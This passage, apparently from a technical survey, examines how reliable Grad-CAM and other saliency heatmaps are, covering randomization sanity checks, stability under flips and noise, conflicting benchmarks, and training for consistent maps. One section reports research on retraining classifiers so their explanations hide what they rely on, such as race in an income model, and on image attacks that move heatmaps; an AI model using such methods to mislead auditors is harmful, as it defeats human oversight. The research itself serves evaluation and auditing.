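The second test compares the heatmaps of a properly trained network with those of a new network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The new network can only memorise which label goes with which image. It gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If the heatmaps from the two networks match, the heatmaps cannot reflect the relation between images and labels.

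Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps using rank correlation, which depends only on how each map orders the pixels, and calculated it both with and without the signs of the values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

Guided backpropagation failed both tests. This method computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel but discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies such a map by the Grad-CAM map, failed too. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to bring out the stripes and pointed ears of the "tiger cat", so that detail may come from the photograph rather than from the evidence the classifier used.

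Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Grad-CAM's maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they broke up into disconnected patches when the training labels were random.

### Newer results for class activation maps

Grad-CAM was the only pure class activation map in the 2018 tests. *SVD-Fusion CAM* repeats the weight test for many methods related to Grad-CAM, using an EfficientNet-B1 that classifies brain scans with 97.9% accuracy. The figures below are absolute rank correlations between the original and new maps, averaged over five random draws on 60 images. A lower figure means the map changed more.

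| Method | Only the class-score layer random | Random down to a middle block | Random down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

Eigen-CAM's correlation is 1.000 because the method ignores the class scores, so randomizing the layer that computes them cannot change its heatmap. *SVD-Fusion CAM* likens both Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM to edge detectors. This seems too harsh for Eigen-CAM, because its correlation falls to 0.387 when the convolutional layers are randomized too. Its heatmap depends on what the network's filters have learned, but not on how the network uses them to choose a class.

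LayerCAM does use the class score, so its 0.920 is more surprising. The figure is probably high because LayerCAM discards negative gradients. With random class weights, about half of the feature maps still get a positive weight, and when there are more than a thousand maps, the sum of a random half looks much like the sum of them all. Grad-CAM keeps both signs, so the random weights largely cancel, and what remains differs from draw to draw. Grad-CAM++ also keeps only positive gradients, which fits its high figure. XGrad-CAM's 0.487 may not carry over to other networks, because the method's derivation assumes that activations are never negative, and in this network they can be.

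Grad-CAM's score of 0.330 may be close to what unrelated maps would get, because averaging correlations without their signs gives a result above zero even when the maps are unrelated. For example, if a smooth map has only about ten regions that vary independently, pairs of unrelated maps will have an average absolute correlation of about 0.27.

In the same paper, the hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 30.7% of images for LayerCAM, 25.4% for HiResCAM and 19.9% for Grad-CAM. Someone choosing among these existing methods by this measure would therefore pick LayerCAM, whose map hardly changes when the classifier's final weights are random.

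### Why passing is not enough

A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and then drew a heatmap of noise would pass both tests, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different map. A faithful explanation must change when the network changes, but passing these tests doesn't show that a heatmap is correct for any particular network.

Grad-CAM passed a 2018 test of whether heatmaps change when the network does, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that it highlights a part of the image that their network cannot use. LayerCAM would not make this mistake on that network, but its heatmap barely changes when the classifier is randomized.

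### Objections to the tests

An unchanged map may also be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Many ImageNet photographs are fairly similar, with a single object in the centre. The brain scans may have the same problem, because two maps that both avoid the black background will correlate even if the method is sound.

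Yona and Greenfeld therefore devised tasks for which the correct map is known and should differ from a random network's. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on these tasks.

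They accept that a method which ignores the network is useless for explaining it. But they argue that Adebayo and colleagues' tasks made guided backpropagation look worse than it is, and that a fairer version of the test may be too weak to separate the methods. However, they judged the maps by eye and did not test class activation maps. A method whose maps change with the network when the evidence is laid out so clearly may still fail to do so on ordinary photographs, where people use it.

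The result can also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found that guided backpropagation maps turned to noise when they randomized the detector EfficientDet-D0. That network has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard artefact that kept the SSIM high.

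SSIM has a more general weakness, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace to its formula. For two patches $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Noise has a covariance of about zero with everything, which makes the factor very small. A noisy method therefore appears to respond strongly to randomization, and raw gradients are noisy. Smooth maps have the opposite problem. If the variances are small compared with $C_2$, the factor is close to 1 whatever the patterns are. This probably explains an oddity in the 2018 results, where Grad-CAM stayed near the top of the SSIM plot alongside the two methods that failed.

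The result also depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the values. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies them by the pixel values. When Adebayo and colleagues tested it in 2018, the rank correlation stayed high if they ignored the signs but dropped to zero almost at once if they included them. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) attributes the resemblance to the multiplication, which makes the map look like the image. Without it, the SSIM was only about half as high. Class activation maps involve a similar multiplication, by feature maps instead of pixels. The choice of measure is still a problem in recent work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports more similarity by Pearson correlation, which compares the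 values themselves, than by rank correlation.

Binder and colleagues also object to the order of randomization. Starting at the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. A region that those layers ignore cannot affect the network's output, even when the upper layers are random. In a VGG-16 with random upper layers, the surface of a lake and an expanse of grass correctly stayed irrelevant. Strong activations also tend to stay important. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, random weights will give the weaker group the larger positive contribution in at most about 3% of draws. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original shape, and it could score better on the test only by becoming less faithful.

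The effect is even stronger in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap barely changed, as expected given how similar the scores were. Testers should therefore check how much the scores changed before expecting the heatmap to change.

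These objections count more against using the tests to rank methods than against the tests themselves. Binder and colleagues recommend checking only whether randomization changes the map, and not preferring one method to another because its map changed more. *SVD-Fusion CAM* treats its own figures for the deeper stages the same way, since results there differ more between random draws than between most methods. Eigen-CAM still does not explain why the network chose one class over another, because we know why its map did not change.

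Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two changes to the test and reported that both make it more reliable. One averages the heatmaps over several slightly altered copies of the image to reduce the influence of noise. The other, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also describes, replaces similarity measures with a check of whether the map's entropy, a measure of its complexity, rises once the whole network is random. The entropy version may suit class activation maps less well, because a blob that moves from the dog to the sky without changing shape keeps the same entropy.

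### Moving the map while keeping the predictions

The randomization tests check whether a map stays the same when the network changes drastically. A map can also change drastically when the network changes little. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained three ImageNet-trained networks to produce both correct answers and misleading heatmaps.

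In one version they moved the heat to the border of the picture, and in another they suppressed whatever had originally been hottest. In a third, they tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in composite images that contained both. These are the results for manipulations aimed at Grad-CAM, with the share of maps that met Heo and colleagues' own threshold for success:

| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
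|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Heat moved to border: accuracy | 71.5% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Heat moved to border: success | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Hottest areas suppressed: accuracy | 72.1% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| Hottest areas suppressed: success | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Maps swapped: accuracy | 71.2% | 75.9% | 71.7% |
| Maps swapped: success (elephant, fire truck) | 1.0%, 70.0% | 76.0%, 87.5% | 4.0%, 0.0% |

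The first two manipulations worked on most of 10,000 images that the networks had not seen in training, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Swapping was much less reliable and failed almost completely on DenseNet121.

A network that keeps similar accuracy after the extra training may rely on different regions than before, because the training could have changed the evidence it uses as well as its maps. Heo and colleagues checked this for one manipulated DenseNet121 by altering parts of the image in the order given by different maps. The original network's map predicted the damage to the manipulated network's score about as well as it predicted the damage to the original network's score. The manipulated network's map did worse than a random order. This suggests that the evidence stayed much the same while the map became wrong, although such tests also have weaknesses.

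ResNet50 ends in pooling and one linear layer, so its map, before the ReLU, still matched the class score exactly after the manipulation. The manipulation may have added a shared pattern to the maps of all the classes, which does not change the predictions. Or it may have moved evidence between positions as it passed through the layers, so that cells at the border of the map respond to an object in the middle of the image. Heo and colleagues' results do not show which of these happened.

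Piland and colleagues designed DiffGradCAM to resist manipulations that make maps uninformative, and created a more advanced set of manipulated networks to test it on. DiffGradCAM compares scores, so it removes a pattern they share. It is less clear that it would help if the network had moved its evidence to the cells at the border, because those cells would then actually contribute to the difference between the scores.

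Heo and colleagues were mainly concerned with audits. They imagined a developer who finds that an income classifier uses race and, instead of fixing it, retrains it to hide this. They demonstrated this on a standard income dataset with another explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the units of each layer, working back from the output to the input. After retraining, the importance assigned to race and sex disappeared from the explanation, and accuracy stayed essentially the same.

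A clean heatmap is therefore weak evidence about a model supplied by someone with an interest in the result, even if the model is accurate. Comparing several explanation methods helps only partly. Manipulations of ResNet50 aimed at Grad-CAM seldom fooled the other methods, but those aimed at relevance propagation often fooled Grad-CAM too. When the goal was an uninformative map, they fooled Grad-CAM in 42% to 66% of images. When the gowas to swap the fire truck and elephant maps, they fooled it in 75% of images for fire truck and 90.5% for elephant. An auditor would do better to change the inputs and measure the effect on the predictions, which is harder to fake, and to ask for the training data or earlier versions of the model.

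## Is the heatmap stable when the image is flipped, recoloured or degraded?

Few people who use heatmaps alter the network, but they all encounter altered images. The same hen may appear in a mirrored photograph, under warmer light or out of focus. If the classifier still labels the image "hen" but the highlighted area has moved from the head to the grass, either the network now relies on something else or the heatmap is unreliable, and we can't tell which from the heatmap alone.

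### What the map should do

Write $M(x)$ for the heatmap of image $x$. Recolouring, blurring or adding noise leaves every object where it was, so the map should be invariant. If $h$ is a change of this kind,

$$M(h(x)) = M(x).$$

Flipping, shifting, rotating and scaling move the objects, and the heat should move with them. The map should then be equivariant. If $g$ is the movement,

$$M(g(x)) = g(M(x)), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad g^{-1}(M(g(x))) = M(x).$$

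Testers use the second form. They flip the image, compute its map, flip the map back and compare it with the original one.

Both requirements apply only if the prediction stays the same, because a network that gives a different answer has computed something different, and its heatmap need not match the old one. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) shows an image of a flamingo that a network still classifies correctly after one alteration but labels as an ibis after another. The Grad-CAM map stays much the same in the first case and changes in the second, as one would hope.

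Most studies count a prediction as unchanged if the top label stays the same, which is a loose criterion. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) gives the example of a blurred photograph of a man with a fish. At a medium blur, the network's top label was still "fish", but its confidence had fallen from 100% to 39%, and the new map had a correlation of −0.31 with the original. It would be odd to expect the same map after such a large drop in confidence.

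Even if the score stays the same, the evidence behind it may change. In a network with pooling and one layer of weights, the score fixes only the average of the unprocessed map. A flip could weaken the contribution of the hen's head and strengthen that of its tail by the same amount, and both maps would then correctly show what each cell contributed. Convolutional networks behave like this to some extent, because a filter that has learned a beak pointing left need not respond to one pointing right. Shifting the image can also change the map. If neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, a shift of 16 pixels moves the pattern by one cell (except near the edges), but a shift of 8 pixels falls between cells and can produce new values everywhere.

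An unstable map can still be a good explanation, because in networks where the map exactly matches the score, the instability comes from the network itself.

### Measuring the similarity of two maps

A very small image might have a heatmap with one row of four cells, (0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1). If the flipped image gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1), turning that map back gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1). The highest value is in the second cell of the original map but in the third cell of this one.

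The Pearson correlation measures how closely the cells of two maps $a$ and $b$ rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

The means are 0.35 and 0.4, the sum in the numerator is 0.24, and the two sums in the denominator are 0.43 and 0.38. The correlation is 0.24/√(0.43 × 0.38), or about 0.59. This suggests moderate agreement, but the hottest cell, which most readers look at first, has moved from the second position to the third. If we had forgotten to flip the second map back, the correlation would have been 0.89, because the heat mostly stayed in place while the contents of the image changed sides.

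Top-k overlap is the share of the k hottest cells that the two maps have in common. For our pair it is 0 with k = 1 and 1 with k = 2. The choice of k matters as much for real images. One common version compares the 1,000 hottest pixels. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of ResNet-50's last feature maps corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024, so for a class activation map this version measures little more than whether the hottest cell is the same.

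SSIM multiplies the pattern factor that Binder and colleagues criticised by a similar comparison of the maps' average brightness, $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$:

$$1 - \frac{(\mu_a - \mu_b)^2}{C_1 + \mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2}.$$

If we treat the four cells as a single patch and use the constants from Daroya and colleagues ($C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.03$), the brightness factor is 0.99, the pattern factor is 0.65 and the SSIM is 0.64.

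Rank-biased overlap compares rankings. Software divides the image into segments of similar colour and ranks them by their average heat in each map. At every depth $d$, one counts how many segments appear in the top $d$ of both rankings, $|A_d \cap B_d|$, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}.$$

A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top of the ranking. If we treat our four cells as segments, the rankings disagree at depth 1 and agree at every greater depth. With $p = 0.9$, the disagreement lowers the score by 0.1, to 0.9. Different measures have given this same pair of maps scores of 0, 0.59, 0.64, 0.9 and 1, so a stability figure means little without the name of the measure.

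### Why stability is not enough

A heatmap can be perfectly stable without containing any information about the network. If it is the same shade of red everywhere, it is invariant to any recolouring of the image and equivariant to any flip, and the SSIM between the heatmaps before and after either change is 1. A fixed blob in the middle of the picture would be nearly as stable, and it would look sensible on ordinary photographs because people tend to put their subject in the centre.

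A test must therefore also score responsiveness, meaning how far the map changes when the prediction changes. This requirement is reasonable, but a correct map may not always meet it. For example, a slight change of colour might switch a network's prediction from one bird species to another, even though the network relied on the wing both times. A map that highlighted the wing in both images would be correct but would get a lower responsiveness score.

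A heatmap can be stable when the image is recoloured or flipped, and change with the label, without being faithful to the network. For example, a program could find the most prominent object in the picture and colour its upper half for some labels and its lower half for the others. Its maps would remain stable when the image was recoloured, flip when it was mirrored and often change with the label, although the program uses no information from inside the network.

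### Two benchmarks with opposite winners

Daroya and colleagues compute consistency as the average SSIM between the maps of an image and its altered copy, over all pairs with the same prediction. For responsiveness (they call it sensitivity) they average 1 − SSIM over pairs with different predictions. These include pairs in which the image is the same but the network is an earlier version of itself, saved during training. This is a gentler test than replacing the weights with random numbers, since the earlier versions are networks that somebody might really have used. The final score is the harmonic mean of consistency $C$ and responsiveness $R$:

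$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2CR}{C+R}.$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. The all-red map has $C = 1$ and $R = 0$, so it scores 0.

They applied this to seven explanation methods, five datasets and eight kinds of trained network, four convolutional and four transformer. They altered the images by changing the blur, contrast, brightness, sharpness and colour, and by shifting, rotating and flipping them. The networks had been trained on images with such changes, so their predictions were likely to stay the same.

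| Method | Overall COSE | Range over five datasets, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 44.0–62.3% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 57.3–65.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 61.33% | 46.1–60.1% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 55.5–59.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 48.0–59.6% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 40.9–56.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 40.3–45.4% |

BlurIG and Guided IG are variants of integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image, and LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

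Grad-CAM had the best score in 65% of the settings, but its overall lead over BlurIG was only 1.4 points, and on ResNet-50 BlurIG did better on average (60.7% against 58.5%). Grad-CAM's weakest result, 44.0%, was on photographs of 200 bird species. Daroya and colleagues suggest that the areas it highlights are too large to show much difference between similar birds. Another possibility is that the network relies on much the same part of the bird whichever species it predicts.

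Grad-CAM++ came last even though its average consistency was second only to Grad-CAM's, so its low score must come from poor responsiveness. If its consistency were 0.9, for example, a COSE of 43% would imply a responsiveness of only 0.28. Poor responsiveness also fits the method's weak response to randomization in *SVD-Fusion CAM*.

A later benchmark reversed the order. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, tested six class activation methods on four networks, using 1,000 images from each of five datasets. They degraded the images with four kinds of random noise, blur, motion blur, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks. Their consistency score is the median rank-biased overlap when the label stays the same. Their responsiveness score measures how well that overlap separates pairs whose label changed from pairs whose label did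 not. It is an area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The robustness score is the product of the two. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.419 | 0.414 | 0.411 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.368 | 0.364 |
| HiResCAM | 0.344 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.229 | 0.224 |
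| Eigen-CAM | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

Grad-CAM++ also came first on the other three networks. The choice of network can't explain the conflict with COSE, because Daroya and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ performed worst on ResNet-50.

The two measures use different image alterations, but their definitions of responsiveness probably matter more. COSE is higher when a map changes a lot as the prediction changes. The AUC depends only on whether the map changes more when the prediction changes than when it doesn't, however small the difference. A method whose maps have a similarity of 0.99 when the label stays the same and 0.95 when it changes would have a perfect AUC of 1, so its robustness score would be 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Its COSE would be under 10%, because its responsiveness on that measure is only 0.05. A second method, with a similarity of 0.5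 in both cases, would have a COSE of 50% but an AUC of 0.5, so its robustness score would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two measures therefore rank these methods in opposite orders, and Grad-CAM++ may well resemble the first.

Neither way of scoring is ideal. A method that changes at random gets a respectable COSE score. The all-red map has a consistency of 1 (if the software breaks ties the same way each time) and a responsiveness of 0.5, so their product is 0.5, which is higher than the score of every method in the table above.

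There are also reasons to doubt the figures of Sarkar and colleagues. At the ResNet-50 layer they used, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give the same heatmap. XGrad-CAM matches the other two because it takes a weighted average of equal gradients, which is the same as a plain average. The three methods should therefore have equal scores, but their scores for Gaussian noise are 0.374, 0.344 and 0.236, so there must be an error in the computation or the reporting. Elsewhere, the results for medium and strong noise agree to the third decimal for every method, and one table ranks HiResCAM above Grad-CAM although the scores it summarises give the opposite order.

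Sarkar and colleagues' explanation of Eigen-CAM's results is easier to believe, because the method ignores the class scores. In their example pictures, its map barely moves whether or not the label changes. They report that it had the best scores of all under mild noise, about 0.64 to 0.76, since mild noise seldom changes the label. But the explanation does not fit the low scores under stronger noise, because a perfectly stable and wholly unresponsive method would score about 0.5, not 0.215. In an appendix, they describe Eigen-CAM's consistency as comparatively weak, which contradicts the pictures.

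COSE is the more credible of the two benchmarks, but it measures stability with SSIM. Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM can be high for smooth maps even when their patterns differ. This would raise the consistency scores of methods that produce coarse, blurry maps and lower their responsiveness scores. A lead of 1.4 points is too little evidence to conclude that "Grad-CAM is the most reliable method".

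### Maps compared with predictions

Rotating an image by 30 degrees makes it harder to classify, so some change in the map is understandable. Tětková and Hansen's *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (2023) allowed for this by comparing the stability of the explanation with that of the prediction.

They altered ImageNet photographs in small steps, changing the brightness, hue, saturation, rotation, scale or position. At each step they recorded the probability of the correct class and the Pearson correlation between the new map and the original, after undoing any movement. They continued until the average probability had dropped by at least 10% at one end of the range. Each series of measurements gives a curve, which they shifted to start at 1. Their score is the area under the correlation curve divided by the area under the probability curve, so a score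 below 1 means that the explanation was less stable than the prediction. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50, from 391 correctly classified images:

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Relevance propagation (most stable version) | 0.923 | 1.053 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
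| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.819 | 0.875 |

Of the 48 combinations of method and alteration, 42 scored below 1. The six exceptions all involved colour or brightness. When the image moved, every method's heatmaps were less stable than the predictions. The scores depend somewhat on the measures used, since a correlation of 0.8 is not equivalent to a probability of 0.8, but the score of 0.127 for rotation is poor on any interpretation.

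Guided backpropagation was among the most stable methods, and its maps also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network. It largely redraws the edges of the photograph, which remain when the brightness changes. Tětková and Hansen checked this with a deletion test, blackening the pixels that each map ranked highest. Guided backpropagation did badly on this test, while the versions of relevance propagation did well on both stability and deletion.

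They did not test any class activation map. Daroya and colleagues found Grad-CAM more consistent than gradient-based methods, so it would probably have scored higher than the plain gradient. But part of that advantage comes from its low resolution, because a map with 49 cells smooths out the fine noise that makes pixel-level gradients unstable. Averaging any noisy map over large blocks would have a similar effect.

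### Training on altered images

Developers routinely train classifiers on flipped, cropped and recoloured copies of their images, a practice called data augmentation. This makes predictions more robust but may not make explanations more stable. Tětková and Hansen trained one ResNet-50 with a wide range of alterations and another with only cropping, flipping and erasing. When they varied the brightness of test images, the two models' explanations were almost equally stable.

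Augmenting the training images may still change which regions the maps highlight. Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025) trained an EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained three more copies with each of seven kinds of augmentation, all from the same initial weights, and compared their Grad-CAM maps with those of the original on 10,000 test images.

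Every kind of augmentation improved accuracy, but the median correlation with the original network's maps was always below 0.5. For many images the correlation was negative, so regions that were hot in one network's map tended to be cool in the other's. Agreement was even worse for the hottest areas, with overlap falling as Dorneles and colleagues narrowed the comparison from the top 20% of pixels to the top 10% and then the top 5%.

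Most values of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, were between 0 and 1. They call this fairly close, but a divergence of 1 isn't close, since it is roughly the value when one network is certain of "frog" and the other gives it 37%.

A larger problem is that the design has only one network trained without augmentation. Two networks trained identically except for the order of the images may also produce different maps, so without a second unaugmented network we can't tell how much of the difference comes from augmentation and how much from retraining. Either way, heatmaps made before a classifier is retrained may not describe it afterwards.

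In *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Won, Bae and Kim (2023) studied more drastic augmentation, which combines several images into one. Mixup blends two photographs. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and splits the label by area, so the result might count as 70% dog and 30% cat. SaliencyMix and RecursiveMix refine CutMix, and PixMix blends a photograph with abstract patterns but keeps its label. All five raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to between 77.4% and 79.2%.

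To see whether the maps became less faithful, Won and colleagues removed small squares of the image, starting with those the map ranked lowest. If the map is right, the network's score should hold up for a long time. But it will also hold up if the network simply copes well with missing squares, which is just what mixed images teach it. They therefore removed squares in random order as well and subtracted that result. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet they found:

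| Training | Lowest-ranked first | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.56 | 16.00 | 57.55 |
| Mixup | 74.78 | 18.69 | 56.09 |
| CutMix | 68.39 | 19.23 | 49.16 |
| SaliencyMix | 67.78 | 20.49 | 47.29 |
| RecursiveMix | 76.87 | 21.16 | 55.71 |
| PixMix | 79.43 | 27.22 | 52.21 |

The ordinary network has the largest difference, and Won and colleagues conclude that mixing images tends to make maps less faithful. But the subtraction favours networks that score low in random order. If the highest possible score is 100, a network that gets 27 in random order can gain at most 73 from a good map, while one that gets 16 can gain 84. As a share of the possible gain, the ordinary network reaches 69% and PixMix 72%, while Mixup and RecursiveMix are level with the ordinary network or slightly above it. Only CutMix (61%) and SaliencyMix (59%) remain clearly worse, so the evidence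 against these two is fairly good, but the general conclusion is doubtful.

Won and colleagues also measured how much of the heat fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM, the share was 54.9% with ordinary training, 52.1% with CutMix, 56.9% with RecursiveMix and 46.2% with PixMix. They attribute much of the harm from mixing to splitting the labels, but PixMix had the lowest share and does not split labels.

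### Adversarial changes to the image

The alterations so far happen by accident or for convenience. An adversarial change is one that somebody has computed to do the most damage with the least visible difference. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by a small step $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the network's error $L$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right).$$

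Sarkar and colleagues tested this attack and two stronger ones. The robustness scores were only slightly lower than for random noise, for example 0.364 against 0.374 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist such attacks, but its average scores match the ordinary network's to three decimal places in every case, so they are a poor basis for judging whether this training helps.

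These attacks are designed to change the prediction, and any effect on the map is incidental. In another kind of attack, the attacker searches for a nearly invisible change to the image that keeps the label but moves the heat wherever they like. Tětková and Hansen cite two 2019 studies, by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou and by Dombrowski and colleagues, as evidence that attackers can manipulate explanations arbitrarily in this way. Unlike the manipulation by Heo and colleagues, this attack doesn't require retraining the network.

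It is possible because a gradient can change enormously while the score hardly changes. Suppose that the score depends on an activation $a$ as

$$S(a) = 2a + 0.01 \sin(1000a).$$

Suppose the score is $2a + 0.01\sin(1000a)$. The sine term never moves the score by more than 0.01, but the gradient, $2 + 10\cos(1000a)$, swings between 12 and −8, and a change of about 0.003 in $a$ can take it from one extreme to the other. A method that uses the gradient as a weight would then turn strong support into strong opposition. According to Zhang and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues address this by making the network's response smoother.

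Grad-CAM is harder to attack when only pooling and one layer of weights follow the feature maps, because the gradients then do not depend on the image. An attacker would have to change the feature maps, which is still possible, but the resulting heatmap would match each cell's real contribution to the score.

### Training for consistent maps

If a classifier's maps are unstable, developers can train it to produce more stable ones. Grad-CAM is differentiable, so the training loss can penalise inconsistent maps as well as wrong answers. *SEAM*, a method for weakly supervised segmentation, does this to get better masks, and others have done it to improve the explanations.

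*Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency* (2021) uses a simple version. For $M$ images without labels, it penalises the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map $E$ of each image and that of its altered copy:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left( E(x_j) - E(\text{Aug}(x_j)) \right)^2.$$

The all-red map reduces this penalty to zero, and the need to classify images correctly doesn't necessarily rule it out. In a ResNet-50, every cell's receptive field is larger than the whole image, so in principle every cell could hold the same evidence and contribute equally to the score. The map would then be uniform and stable, and it would correctly show each cell's contribution, but it wouldn't show where in the image the evidence was.

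Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, avoid this by also comparing each map with the maps of other images. Let $T_i$ be the crop, flip or change of scale applied to image $x_i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the transformed map of image $i$ and the map of the transformed image $j$. The penalty for image $i$ in a group of $n$ is

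$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where the constant $\tau$ is 0.5. It is small if a map matches its own altered copy and differs from the rest. For groups of 32 images, identical maps would give log 32, or 3.47, and a perfect result would be about 1.65. These are the results on ImageNet:

| | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, consistent | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, consistent |
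|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.76% | 66.37% | 76.13% | 74.60% |
| Heat inside the object's box | 54.47% | 65.83% | 54.77% | 71.75% |
| Consistency penalty | 3.19 | 2.59 | 3.15 | 2.64 |

The penalty for the ordinary networks is not far from the value it would have if the maps were identical. Training lowers the penalty by about a third of its possible range but reduces accuracy by 1.5 to 3.4 points. The comparison with other images pushes maps apart even when two photographs both have their subject in the middle and should have similar maps.

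The rise from 54.77% to 71.75% measures plausibility, though it is striking because nobody told the network where the objects were. Pillai and colleagues argue that a map should mark the most discriminative parts and need not cover the whole object. They also tested the maps by adding pixels back to an image in the order of the heatmap. The area under the resulting probability curve rose from 0.486 to 0.522, where higher is better. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it has the problem that Won and colleagues noticed. It compares two different networks, and the retrained one may simply be better at recognising partial images.

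Zhang and colleagues go further and specify what the map should be. They take an ordinary network's Grad-CAM map of a clean photograph as the correct answer, and train a second network to reproduce it from a blurred, discoloured or darkened copy. The training minimises

$$L = L_y + \omega L_M,$$

where $L_y$ is the error in the label, $L_M$ is the mean squared difference between the two maps, and $\omega$ sets the balance. In one version, the network also has to estimate how badly the image is degraded.

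This made the network classify degraded images more accurately and brought its maps closer to those for the clean images. Training on degraded images without the map penalty was not enough. With colour shifts, it left accuracy about the same and moved the maps further from the clean ones. In a study, 32 participants rated how well each map represented the label of a blurred image. Their average ratings out of 10 were 7.8 for the clean image's map, 6.0 to 7.2 for the retrained network's map and 3.1 to 5.0 for the ordinary network's map, depending on the blur.

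Zhang and colleagues call similarity to the clean map "CAM Faithfulness", a different sense of faithfulness from the one used so far. They acknowledge that the ordinary network's drifting map shows which parts of the blurred image are important to that network. If the network is responding to the man instead of the fish, a map of the man is the faithful one in the earlier sense. It is also more useful to a person deciding whether to trust the answer, because it shows that the blur has made the network respond to the wrong thing.

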